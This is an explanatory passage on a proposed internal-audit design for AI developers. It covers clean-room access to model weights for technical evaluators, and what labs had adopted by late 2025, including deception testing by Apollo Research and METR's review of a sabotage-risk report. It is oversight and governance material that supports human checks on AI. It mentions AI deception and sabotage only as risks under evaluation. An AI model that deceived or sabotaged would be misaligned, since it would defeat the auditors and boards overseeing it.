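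Internal auditors normally have access to everything they need, but a leak of model weights could cause a catastrophe. The proposal gives general auditors ordinary access to policies and governance documents. Technical evaluators would examine weights and safety test records in a "clean room", a computer environment from which they can't export data. The company could also limit the duration of their access and the number of queries they make. An in-house head of audit could bring in outside specialists while keeping the most sensitive material inside the company. If auditors can't see the technical evidence, they should state that they offer only limited assurance.

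Companies had adopted some of these parts by December 2025, mostly for outside evaluators. OpenAI had given Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, limited access to the hidden reasoning of two models. METR, another evaluator, had reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, relying mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions. Many developers had also committed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires them to assign responsibility for assurance on systemic risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it doesn't require an internal audit function.

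Gomez and colleagues found little evidence at the time that assurance covered governance or company-wide controls. The full design was still a proposal. It included a risk register, an audit universe built from controls, and a plan approved by the board. Its ratings and audit days are illustrative and don't come from any company.
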